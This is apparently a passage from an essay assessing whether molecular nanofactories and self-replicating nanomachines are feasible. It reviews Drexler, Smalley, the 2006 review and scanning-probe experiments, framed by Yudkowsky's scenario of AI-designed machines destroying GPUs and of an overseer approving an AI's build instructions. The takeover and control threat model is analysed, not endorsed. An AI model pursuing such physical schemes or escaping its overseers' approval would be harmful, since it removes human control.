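Stopping new GPUs from being made looks simpler, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Shutting down its plants would halt most production for a while, but people would rebuild, as Yudkowsky expected them to after a nuclear strike on the factories. Chip plants also already filter dust from their air, and the filters would obstruct airborne machines too.

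The target is also growing. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million AI chips in data centres by the end of 2028, ten times the number in August 2026. Those numbers are probably H100-equivalents too, and each new chip equals several older ones in computing power, so the number of physical chips should grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 added 2 million H100-equivalents. A ban would still have to hold against new designs for as long as the danger lasted, and its enforcers would learn of a successful evasion only when somebody used it.

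### Factories instead of free replicators

Most designers of molecular factories are not trying to build what Yudkowsky calls "self-replicating open-air nanosystems." Drexler told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015) that the manufacturing proposals in *Engines of Creation* are distinct from the later ones in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). In the later proposals, fixed arrays of devices guide reactive molecules together. Drexler and Phoenix also use this approach in their 2004 case against self-replication.

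Many of these designs use Merkle's broadcast architecture for control. Freitas and Merkle explain that the plan can stay in one ordinary computer, which sends each instruction to all the constructors at once, for example as pressure waves through the surrounding fluid. In Merkle's description, a constructor is barely able to interpret an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". It stores no information about what it is building, and it stops working when the signal stops. By contrast, a bacterium carries the full plan for copying itself, as would the assembler that Drexler proposed in 1986.

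Freitas and Merkle expect broadcast control to make the part that must copy itself smaller and simpler, to let operators switch it quickly to a new product, and to prevent it from copying itself out of control, because it has no plan of its own. They compare it with the cell, where the nucleus sends out messages and up to ten million ribosomes carry them out. The comparison also points to a weakness that they do not discuss in that passage. Ribosomes carry out a virus's messages just as they do the cell's, which is how a virus multiplies. A broadcast-controlled constructor would likewise build whatever the sender asked for, so its safety depends on who controls the central computer.

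Broadcast control is useful for an approval-bounded agent because no sequence of instructions the AI proposed would run in the vessel until the overseer released it. She could send the instructions for the product and hold back those for copying. She might still be unable to tell what a long sequence would build.

A factory of this kind could still make enough machines to destroy GPUs without the machines replicating in the open air. Treder allows that molecular manufacturing might produce nanobots, but says no credible researcher expects them to feed or copy themselves. If a gram of devices were enough for each of 20 million AI chips, the total would be 20 tonnes, and somebody could deliver it because most of the chips sit in large buildings with known addresses. Searching everywhere would take more, since a milligram for every square metre of the world's land comes to about 150,000 tonnes,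 roughly the cargo of one large ore carrier. Both amounts rest on guesses about what a device could do, but a factory that could copy itself every hour could make either.

Without replication, the effects of a mistake would be limited. The machines' owners could release one batch in one place, wait for it to run out of energy or wear out, and check its effects before making another. An overseer would get feedback from each release, much as drug regulators do from successive trials. But the process would be slower, and the GPU owners would see the first release and start to prepare. The free-living swarm in Yudkowsky's version could act before anyone had time to respond and keep patrolling without new supplies.

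The change weakens the long-term ban most. Devices that wear out need replacing, so the factories would have to keep running, and their owners would have to stay in power, for as long as people might try to make new GPUs. Most of the difficulty would then be in keeping political control for many years, which an AI could not do by solving a design problem once in a laboratory.

Treder wrote in his paper that molecular factories would be no more autonomous than inkjet printers. Jim Logajan replied on the newsgroup where the paper appeared that a factory able to make anything is nothing like a printer, and that one clever enough to refuse dangerous orders might also be clever enough to escape. John Novak pointed out that some researchers were already proposing self-replicating nanobots, and that a safe design would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. If Novak is right, the owner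 of the first such factory would have to stop other people from misusing similar factories, as well as from building a dangerous AI.

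## Whether physics and chemistry allow it

The newsgroup argument with Treder was about who would control molecular factories. Chemists and physicists have argued since at least 1990 about whether anyone could build one. Some mean the sealed factory and others the free-living replicator, and an objection that would rule out the replicator may matter little for the factory.

### Drexler's case

In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed building molecular machines from designed proteins. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he tried to show that much stiffer machines would also work. He devoted seven chapters to physical principles, including vibration, energy loss and chemical damage, and six to components and complete factories. Only the last two chapters discuss how to build such machines starting from existing laboratory methods.

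The case that molecular nanotechnology is possible starts, as in *Engines of Creation*, with the molecular machines in living cells, which work despite heat and quantum effects. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second.

Drexler also claims that engineers could use far stiffer materials than protein. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no animal has diamond bones because of how evolution works. Weak forces hold a protein in shape, so a mutation that swaps one of its parts often changes the shape slightly, and the change is occasionally useful. A densely bonded solid offers fewer such small improvements. Evolution also cannot preserve a half-built machine that is useful only when complete. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale.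 If this explanation is right, the absence of diamond machinery in nature is poor evidence that such machinery wouldn't work.

To assemble such materials, a machine would need positional control. Molecules in a flask meet in every orientation, so a chemist who wants a reaction at one site has to choose ingredients that will react there and nowhere else. A machine that carries a reactive molecule to its site can avoid reactions at equally reactive sites nearby, because the molecule never touches them. Drexler defended this claim in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley that Baum introduced for a chemists' magazine. Drexler added that a machine could hold two molecules in the best orientation while they collided more than a trillion times a second. He thought that, with suitable ingredients,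 it could carry out millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches a bit.

The last argument is that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so a factory full of tiny arms could make far more per kilogram of machinery than an ordinary factory.

Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. In 1990 he compared it to the calculations of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. The method is to choose designs that are easy to analyse and leave a wide margin for error, even if better designs exist. Drexler chose computers that work by sliding diamond rods, for instance, because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. Freitas used the same approach in 1998 to design an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum pressure tank one micron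 wide. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, and that filling it to only 1,000 would let it deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Freitas's exact design may well not work, though they expect that some other design could far outdo blood. A wide margin protects a design against errors in the quantities its designer calculated, but not against a side reaction that nobody considered. Drexler said in 2003 that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but thorough public checks of the whole book are hard to find. In 2024 Rintamaki began a chapter-by-chapter review, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. It covers the first five chapters and leaves those on errors, energy loss and mechanosynthesis for later instalments. Most of the chemists' objections concern the subjects of those later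 chapters.

### How much the arm would shake

Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, quoted Robert Silby, an MIT chemist, who objected that molecules vibrate and bend, and so would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and machines work anyway, but he agreed that vibration from heat becomes a crucial problem for machines this small.

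Its size is easy to estimate if one treats the arm as a spring. At temperature *T*, a spring stores an average energy of ½*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A spring of stiffness *s* that has moved a distance *x* from rest stores ½*sx*². Setting the two equal gives the typical distance, σ, by which heat pushes the tip out of place:

σ = √(*kT*/*s*)

At room temperature, about 300 K, *kT* is roughly 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, so that a force of a billionth of a newton moves the tip by 0.1 nm, then σ is about 0.02 nm. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nm apart, so the tip would usually stay within a small fraction of a bond length of its target.

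The arm Drexler designed is 100 nm long and 30 nm thick, and has 49 parts besides its base, according to Freitas and Merkle. The engineering formula for a bending rod gives a rough check on whether an arm this size could be stiff enough. A solid diamond rod with those dimensions, fixed at one end, would have a stiffness of about 125 N/m at the tip, and heat would move the tip by about 0.006 nm. A real arm would be softer because it has joints and hollow sections. Drexler prefers diamondoid because of its stiffness. A rod of typical protein would be several hundred times softer than diamond, and heat would move its tip by about 0.1 nm, or two thirds of a bond length.

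The error rate depends strongly on the arm's stiffness. Simple statistics put the chance that a 10 N/m arm is a full bond length off target at about 4 in 100 trillion, counting one direction of movement at one instant. But an error of half a bond length might be enough to put the molecule on the wrong atom, and the chance of an error that large is about 1 in 6,500, far too high for a machine of millions of atoms. Making the arm four times as stiff halves the wobble, which cuts the chance of a half-bond error to about 4 in 100 trillion.

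Drexler calculated that his arm might make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. He also sketched a simpler assembler of about 20 million atoms, which Freitas and Merkle describe as tolerating one error in 10⁸. At that rate, if building a copy took one operation per atom, about 82 per cent of copies would have no flaw.

The spring estimate treats the arm as the only thing that moves, but Freitas and Merkle stress that stiffness matters along the whole loop from the tool's tip, through the machine's frame, to the object it is working on. If the arm and the support for that object each have a stiffness of 10 N/m, together they behave like a spring of 5 N/m, and the wobble rises to 0.03 nm. The shell that holds the arm's base also has to be stiff, and Freitas and Merkle apply the same formula to it.

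The formula also omits wear, radiation damage and a tip that has picked up the wrong molecule. Most importantly, it gives the probable position of the tool, not the result of the reaction. Two molecules can meet exactly where intended and still form the wrong bond or stay stuck to the tool. The formula is a fairly good answer to Silby's point about vibration, but most of the later argument has been about chemistry.

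### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, was the most prominent critic of molecular assemblers. In 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. His "fat fingers" objection is that a chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space. An assembler would need several manipulators to control them all, and there would be no room for these because they would also be made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom would often bond to the manipulator, which could then not release it.

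Critics had already raised the problem of sticking in 1990. Garfinkel wrote that a robot arm could probably pick up a lone atom, since lone atoms react with almost anything, but that releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that an assembler would generally handle small reactive molecules, not single atoms. A specialised tool with a standard handle would hold each molecule. Enzyme-like machinery would pick the molecules out of the surrounding liquid and load them onto the tools, and a conveyor belt would carry the loaded tools to the arm.

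He made much the same reply to Smalley in 2003. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers that grip individual atoms, and said he had never proposed such fingers. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to neighbouring atoms, which hold them in place. This seems right but incomplete. Smalley agreed that nobody could build a machine with such fingers and took it as progress that Drexler agreed too, but he argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers to control them.

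Smalley then turned to enzymes. He argued that if the assembler's tools resemble enzymes, they need water, and the machine can make little beyond the materials of living things. Biology, he said, cannot make silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If the tools work without water, he argued, they need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". He also asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect damaged ones.

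Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes and no living cells. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond with reactions in solution or in hot gas, and he proposed adding control over position to such reactions. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could serve some of the functions that water serves in a cell. He would handle damage with spare parts and redundant production lines, as ordinary factories do.

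The claim about water was the weakest part of Smalley's argument. Chemists grow diamond from gas without any water, so controlled chemistry does not require it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote to the same magazine the following year that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Drexler was describing his own critics, but the objection has had few defenders since.

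Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but mostly not the one you want, because to get that one the atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, designers could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of combinations would work reliably.

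Whether an assembler could work depends largely on the length of that list. The assembler needs enough reactions to build all its own parts, including the tools and whatever reloads them, and each reaction has to succeed nearly every time. Garfinkel had similarly asked in 1990 how a small set of tools could build a wide range of products, given that biology seems to need a specially shaped protein for nearly every fragment it handles. Drexler answered that a long series of simple operations can make a complicated thing. The 65 reaction sequences that the Nanofactory Collaboration later calculated partly answer both critics. They suggest that a short list might be enough for diamond, which has the same simple structure throughout, but they provide little evidence about other materials.

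There is also a dispute about the burden of proof. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist whom Garfinkel interviewed, noticed that one of Drexler's computer parts contained an especially unstable ring of four atoms. Drexler replied that chemists call a molecule unstable partly because it reacts with copies of itself, which it would never meet inside a machine, and said that Danheiser agreed. Garfinkel was not persuaded about the structure, but admitted that such arguments were unproductive, since Drexler could always replace a bad part. Because Drexler's general claim does not depend on any single design, it is hard to refute, and the failure to refute it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

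### What the 2006 review found

Both of Drexler's letters called for an independent scientific review. The nearest thing to one came in 2006 from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The reviewers had doubts about self-assembly, and they also considered manufacturing that directs each reaction to a chosen site. They accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions that would eventually be attainable, or the error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Nobody could therefore confidently predict how complex or how nearly perfect the products would be.

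They also thought it impossible to predict which lines of research would lead to systems much better than living ones. They recommended funding experiments to test the theoretical models instead of arguing further.

Both sides have reason to dislike this conclusion. The reviewers treated Drexler's calculated error rates and speeds as theory that only experiments could confirm. But Smalley's short list is a prediction about the range of attainable reactions, so the reviewers' doubts apply to it as well. They neither ruled out site-by-site manufacturing nor endorsed it. The review is now twenty years old, and it explicitly assessed what people could predict at the time.

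### Surfaces, leaks and soft tools

The atoms at the surface of a solid have fewer neighbours than those inside, and may rearrange to compensate. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, one side points out that when people make very small round diamonds, the outer layer or two of carbon turns into graphite. A machine with thin diamond parts is mostly surface, so this change could ruin it. The other side replies that the surface has to be finished properly. Adamantane is a piece of the diamond lattice with only ten carbon atoms, and hydrogen atoms cap its outer bonds. It melts at 270 °C and recrystallises on cooling, without becoming graphite.

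Adamantane shows that a tiny finished piece of diamond can be stable. A surface under construction may not be, because the machine has to remove hydrogen wherever it adds carbon, and the exposed atoms could bond to each other, to the tool or to a stray molecule first. Designers would have to keep each bare patch small and show that it holds its shape until the next piece arrives, for every kind of edge and corner the machine builds.

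The physicist Philip Moriarty, of the University of Nottingham, raised difficulties about an earlier stage. His detailed critique of Freitas's scheme for taking the first steps towards diamond mechanosynthesis appeared on Soft Machines, a blog by the physicist Richard Jones. Phoenix defended the approach in reply, and their correspondence ran to 56 pages. Such a scheme must start with a microscope tip, whose last few atoms determine which reactions it will cause. Its operators must therefore find out how those atoms are arranged and keep them that way while the tip touches one reactive surface after another. Defenders of hard nanotechnology point out that such microscopes already position things with atomic precision at room temperature. That answers doubts about positioning but does not show that the same tip can go on to build a solid object thousands of atoms deep.

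The blogger bhauth makes a much broader chemical case against microscopic machines that copy themselves and outperform living cells. One objection is that very small parts stick to each other strongly, so they would clump inside the machine without water between them. A vacuum inside would be even worse, because the machine must keep bringing in raw material and some gas would leak in each time. Bhauth thinks tiny pumps would use too much energy to remove this gas, if they could work at all.

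Another objection is that enzymes have to change shape to grip their ingredients and to use the energy of one reaction to drive another. Molecules flexible enough to do this shake violently at room temperature, so mounting one on a rigid arm as a tool would achieve little. If bhauth is right, proteins are soft because their work requires it, and Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to attribute this softness mainly to the needs of evolution.

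Simulated tools for building diamond are the obvious counterexample, since they don't resemble enzymes. Bhauth acknowledges the simulations but replies that the reactions need a high vacuum and ingredients too reactive for any enzyme-like system to make. One reader of the post complained that many of its objections assume only one thing about a cell changes at a time. A machine that ran on electricity or moving rods, instead of energy-carrying molecules, could bring power through the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting in gas. Another reader accepted that all the physical difficulties were real but saw no reason to think they couldn't be overcome, and proposed hybrids with rigid parts for some jobs and biological methods for others.

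Bhauth also asks how a machine with a diamond shell could reproduce, since it could not take the shell apart at low temperature. In theory, Drexler's simple assembler avoids this problem because it keeps its workspace closed and pushes the product out as a growing block, so it never has to split in two as a bacterium does.

Bhauth's objections are much less serious for a factory, where an ordinary pump the size of a suitcase can maintain the vacuum and a chemical plant can supply the reactive ingredients. The device in Yudkowsky's example would have to maintain its own vacuum and make its own ingredients from air, outdoors and within a few microns. The objections do not prove that this is impossible, and at one point bhauth relies on the weak argument that, if somebody a little cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could build such machines, bhauth would at least be able to see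 how. But nobody has published a complete design that answers all the objections.

### How fast copies could multiply

Smalley said in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle reply that his two objections are about mechanosynthesis, not replication. They are right that replication needs no extra law of physics, since any machine that can make and assemble all its own parts can make a copy of itself. Energy limits how fast it can do so. The estimate that follows uses round numbers and does not describe an actual design.

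Exponential growth itself is not much of an obstacle. One bacterium-sized machine might weigh 10⁻¹⁵ kg. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as much, which is about 60 doublings, since 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸. If each doubling took an hour, that would take two and a half days.

A diamond cube one micron wide, powered by sunlight and taking its carbon from carbon dioxide, would weigh about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. Splitting carbon dioxide into carbon and oxygen takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so the cube would need about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ joules to make its own weight in carbon. Sunlight delivers around 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If the cube captured a fifth of the light falling on its top face, it would collect 4 × 10⁻¹¹ watts and have enough energy after about 50 minutes.

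No machine reaches the theoretical minimum. If nine tenths of the captured energy were wasted on breaking the wrong bonds, running pumps or moving parts, a copy would take about 8 hours, and a tonne about 20 days. The time also depends on shape and size. A flat machine a tenth of a micron thick would catch ten times as much light for its weight as a one-micron cube, while a ten-micron cube would take ten times as long to copy itself. The supply of carbon would not limit the speed. Air holds little carbon dioxide, but its molecules move so fast that enough to build a copy would reach the one-micron cube in less than a second, if the cube could catch them all.

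Yudkowsky and Soares report that many strains of algae double in ten to twenty hours and that one recent strain takes just over two. By this estimate, a fairly wasteful diamond machine would grow about as fast as algae, and faster only if its designers kept the losses well below tenfold. Diamond also takes more energy to make, because it stores three times as much chemical energy by volume as cholesterol and ten to twelve times as much as wood. A machine that built diamond from plants could run out of energy with plenty of carbon left over.

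According to Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Freitas calculated that machines about a micron wide, living only on sunlight and air, could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. The simple cube gives a similar answer. A layer one micron thick over the whole Earth would weigh about 1.8 billion tonnes, which a single cube would reach after 89 doublings. At 50 minutes each, that takes about three days, or about thirty with tenfold losses. Both times are probably too short for a real release, because they assume that the wind spreads the machines evenly from the start. A dense cloud would begin to shade itself long before it had gone round the world.

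Yudkowsky and Soares explain why Freitas's result is not a limit on how fast such machines could spread, as he took it to be. He assumed that most of each machine's weight would be shielding against radiation, because *Nanosystems* assumes that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Drexler made that assumption out of caution, to show that the machines would work even in bad conditions. For Freitas's purpose it was the opposite of cautious, because lighter machines would multiply faster. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the result a middling estimate and say the true minimum might be three hours or thirty days.

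These figures cover only energy. They apply to a machine that can already make all its parts from air, so they are not evidence against Smalley or bhauth, who doubt that such a machine could exist. The figures also apply only if the machine needs no scarce elements. Algae often stop growing for lack of iron, and a machine that needed a metal catalyst might face the same limit.

### Forbidden, possible or within reach

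Smalley comes closest to arguing that physics forbids the machines, but he told Drexler that the central problem was "primarily chemistry". Neither of his finger objections involves a conservation law or the laws of thermodynamics. Bhauth rejects only microscopic replicators that outperform living cells, which does not rule out a factory in a vacuum chamber. The heat and energy estimates above show no violation of physical law by either machine, but they leave out most of the chemistry.

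Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and Yudkowsky hold that the machines are possible in principle. For the sealed factory, this is a reasonable reading of the evidence if the list of reliable reactions turns out to be long enough. The 2006 reviewers thought nobody could know that in advance, and a careful reader of Drexler and Smalley's letters could reach the same view without siding with Smalley.

Almost nobody claims that people could build either machine with present tools. Drexler told Smalley that it would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list on a website run by supporters, opens with the statement that a great many challenges stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even if such machines are physically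 possible, the first AIs smarter than people might not be able to build them. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because they think most of the difficulty is in the thinking.

Premise 4 in the argument about GPUs requires machines that work outdoors to be possible in principle, and the evidence for these is much thinner than for other machines. Freitas and Merkle quote a scientist named Vogel, who wrote in 2001 that man-made nanosystems would do many things, but that a robot able to move through space, recognise a chemically complex environment and copy itself would remain "the fabric of dreams". Machines that hunted GPUs while replicating in the open air would need all three abilities. Bacteria have them in a simple form, so the combination breaks no law of nature. But bacteria usually recognise molecules that touch their surface, and they would have very little contact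 with a GPU sealed in a plastic package inside a metal case.

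## What laboratories have built so far

By 2023 nobody had used a machine to build even a crude solid object atom by atom, according to Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who criticised Freitas's scheme for diamond. He was answering questions for *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a review of the field by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Moriarty said researchers had concentrated on pushing, pulling and sliding atoms across surfaces, and that routinely picking up an atom and then dropping it was a much harder problem.

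### Writing with single atoms

All the experiments in the table used the sharp tip of a scanning probe microscope. Temperatures are in kelvin (K), a scale that starts at absolute zero. Room temperature is about 300 K.

| Year | What the team did | Surface | Temperature | How the tip acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms | Nickel | 4 K | Dragged loosely held atoms sideways |
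| 1999 | Joined an iron atom to one carbon monoxide molecule, then to a second | Silver | 13 K | Carried each molecule to the iron |
| 2003 | Took out one silicon atom and filled the gap with another | Silicon | 80 K | Pressed on the atom until its bonds broke |
| 2005 | Spelled "Sn" with 19 tin atoms | Germanium | Room temperature | Made neighbouring atoms swap places |
| 2008 | Spelled "Si" with 12 silicon atoms | Tin on silicon | Room temperature | Exchanged atoms between tip and surface |
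| 2014 | Drew a cross with 20 bromide ions | Table salt | Room temperature | Picked ions up and pressed them back in |

The 1990 team, at IBM, used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures the tiny electric current that flows between its tip and a surface. In the usual procedure, described by Hla (2005), the operator lowers the tip until it pulls on the atom, moves it sideways so that the atom follows, and raises it to leave the atom behind. Foresight Institute's *Building atom-by-atom on insulator at room temperature* explains that the xenon had no covalent bond (a strong bond in which atoms share electrons) to the nickel, so a gentle force was enough to slide the xenon. Atoms held so weakly would drift away at higher temperatures. The team did not know what kind of atom was at the very end of its tip.

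In the 1999 experiment, Wilson Ho and his colleague Lee at Cornell made new chemical bonds. Physics Today's *Creating and Characterizing Individual Molecular Bonds with a Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2000) printed images of both products, iron carbonyl and iron dicarbonyl. According to Cornell Chronicle's *CU physicists probe secrets of chemical bonding, a molecule at a time* (1999), a carbon monoxide molecule that happened to stick to the tip made the microscope's images sharper, which let the physicists see where on the silver each molecule was attached. In 2000, another group carried out every step of a textbook reaction on single molecules. They split iodine off two molecules with electrons from the tip, pulled the remaining carbon rings together, and used more electrons to join them.

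Mechanosynthesis uses mechanical positioning to do what electric current did in that reaction. Oyabu, Custance and colleagues (2003) came much closer to this in *Mechanical Vertical Manipulation of Selected Single Atoms by Soft Nanoindentation*. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on a tip at the end of a tiny vibrating beam. They lowered the tip towards one silicon atom until the vibration suddenly changed, then withdrew it and took another image. The atom was gone and its neighbours had not moved. When they repeated the procedure over the gap, a single atom from the tip filled it. They applied no voltage between tip and surface, so the process was purely mechanical.

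Sugimoto (2009), in *Atom Manipulation on Semiconductor Surfaces*, infers that removing a silicon atom from the surface broke at least three strong covalent bonds, and that putting another in its place may have formed three new ones. This is good evidence that a machine can make and break strong bonds at a chosen site. It is weaker evidence that a machine can build new structures, because the gap already fit a silicon atom and filling it only restored the original surface.

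Sugimoto's group then moved to room temperature. The tin letters of 2005 took more than 120 swaps over nine hours. The team found the 2008 method by accident, when the tip picked up atoms while they were trying to take an image. Abe and Sugimoto explain in *"Atomic Pen" Performed with Force Microscopy* that, to control the effect, they kept the tip over the chosen atom to within 0.01 nm, about a fifteenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The National Institute for Materials Science's *A new manipulation method based on atomic force microscopy* (2008) credits theorists in Madrid and Prague with explaining why the method worked. The last atom of the tip and the atom below it briefly form a pair, whose mechanical properties control the exchange.

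Most of the difficulty came from the tip. Some tips deposited only tin, some only silicon, and some alternated between the two. The operators had to find the right tip for each job, which is why 12 atoms took an hour and a half. Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology* reports that the new method was about ten times faster than moving atoms sideways. For only the atoms in the finished letters, the time per atom fell less, from about 28 minutes to seven and a half, though the letters and surfaces were different.

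In 2014, physicists at the University of Basel made a Swiss cross from bromide ions in the surface of salt. It took six hours, or 18 minutes per ion. Salt is an electrical insulator, and atoms on an insulator generally slip more easily than atoms bonded to a semiconductor. To keep the ions from slipping, the team exchanged ions within the top layer of the salt. The microscope tip picked up a bromide ion, moved to a new site, and came down 0.1 nm closer than before to press the ion in.

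The Foresight Institute reports that about 95 per cent of these placements succeeded. At that rate, the chance of placing all 20 ions correctly at the first attempt would be about 36 per cent, but the operators could look at the surface and try again. Drexler's simple assembler could tolerate only one error in 100 million operations, and a failure rate of one in 20 is five million times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because an error that somebody sees and corrects does no lasting damage, but a machine without an image of each site would need another way to detect errors.

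### Ten months on diamond

None of these surfaces was diamond, the material that Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with. titotal's review explains the difficulty using one of the computer studies they took part in. The simulated tool holds a pair of carbon atoms at its end, lowers them onto a diamond surface, where they bond, and then has to pull away without them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

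The study calculated the energy of each step in electronvolts; breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 3.5. Touching the surface released about 3, so the pair would attach readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind would take about 5, and taking the carbon away again would take less. In simulations of the movement, the tool failed four times out of five when germanium atoms held the carbon, and every time when silicon atoms did. A later paper claimed that a better simulation of the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this surprising but did not feel qualified to dismiss it. One reader suggested that the earlier energy calculation had left out the atoms' vibrations, which could favour leaving the carbon behind.

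The calculations also showed that the tools could ruin each other. Two tools would fuse if their loaded ends touched, and a loaded tool that brushed against the side of another would pull hydrogen off it. An array of tools would therefore need some way to keep them apart.

Freitas and Merkle's group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, began informally in 2000. By 2010 it reported 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, but it had very little money. It valued the time and equipment that members gave at about $200,000 a year until 2007, and it wanted between $1 million and $5 million a year. According to titotal's description of its roadmap, the group planned to have machines assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and factories on sale by 2030.

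Moriarty ran the collaboration's only experimental team. He had joined despite doubts about the scheme, but he thought some of the best-known objections to it were wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him saying that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, and reports his hope that by 2040 researchers could assemble structures by instructing a computer. A British public funding body gave the work $3 million for five years from October 2008. The team planned to make the first tools the collaboration had designed and test its reactions.

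After ten months the team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Moriarty told titotal that another group was the first to image single atoms on diamond with an atomic force microscope. Operators need such images to tell whether a carbon atom has reached the surface.

His explanation is that silicon is easier to work with in the laboratory. The end of a tip often loses its sharp arrangement of atoms. On silicon, an operator can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing the tip gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Silicon surfaces also take much less work to prepare than good diamond surfaces, since heating a silicon sample to about 1,200 °C and letting it cool produces large flat areas.

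Simulations of an ideal tool on an ideal surface could not have predicted these delays. Better instruments or faster tip repair might remove them, and Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could automate tip preparation. His difficulties therefore do not show that diamond mechanosynthesis is impossible, but a problem with the microscope can leave all 65 calculated reaction sequences untested.

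Moriarty's team moved to silicon, where it had more success. Pairs of atoms on one common silicon surface tilt to one side, and the team learned to flip a chosen pair with the tip. This made an atomic-scale mechanical switch but added no atoms to the surface.

titotal called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" in 2023, having found barely any mention of it in the literature after 2013. The collaboration itself seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Some of the work had by then moved into a company. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a blog post whose author describes his own career, says that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 alongside two of the most prominent proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology, and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017. A reader of titotal's review had heard of at least two private companies pursuing mechanosynthesis. Companies have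 less reason than universities to publish what they find, so a shortage of papers does not prove that the research stopped. Nor does a company's existence prove that it has made anything.

titotal guessed that at the 2023 pace of research nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Forecasts on this subject have a poor record. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010, and in the mid-1990s Drexler's rough figure was 2015.

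### Yudkowsky's reply

In his reply to the review, Yudkowsky did not claim that anyone had built diamond this way. He endorsed another reader's comment and said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build carbon lattices mechanically.

The word "diamondoid" was already causing confusion. Chemists usually apply it to a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons such as adamantane, but the Nanofactory Collaboration uses it for many stiff solids, including carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. A reader who takes Yudkowsky's "diamondoid" in the collaboration's sense will not think a failure on diamond settles much.

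titotal thought the new name was worse. Covalent bonds hold together the molecules of every living thing, so the phrase describes ordinary bacteria equally well. Presumably Yudkowsky meant machines that use strong bonds in places where cells use weak ones. But titotal pointed out that weak bonds are often useful, because a tool has to let go of what it carries, and the simulated germanium tool had trouble with exactly that.

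Another reader raised a more serious difficulty. Machines without the stiffness of diamondoid would work more like living cells, where molecules drift about, each step sometimes fails, and other machinery has to repair and recycle the parts. Such machines may be no easier to design than diamondoid ones. If Yudkowsky's machines need not contain diamond, as his new wording allows, Moriarty's failed experiments are little evidence against them, but Drexler's calculations of error rates no longer support them either, because those calculations assume stiff arms.

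Both sides thought a diamondoid nanofactory was unlikely. The reader who began the discussion gave a 50 per cent chance that some kind of very powerful nanofactory would eventually appear, and a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal put the chance that a diamondoid factory was possible at between 0 and 10 per cent, but was over 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Both described these numbers as guesses. They disagreed mainly about whether a million cooperating superintelligent systems could invent such machines within a few years, which the history of human experiments can't settle.

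### Machines of DNA and other molecules

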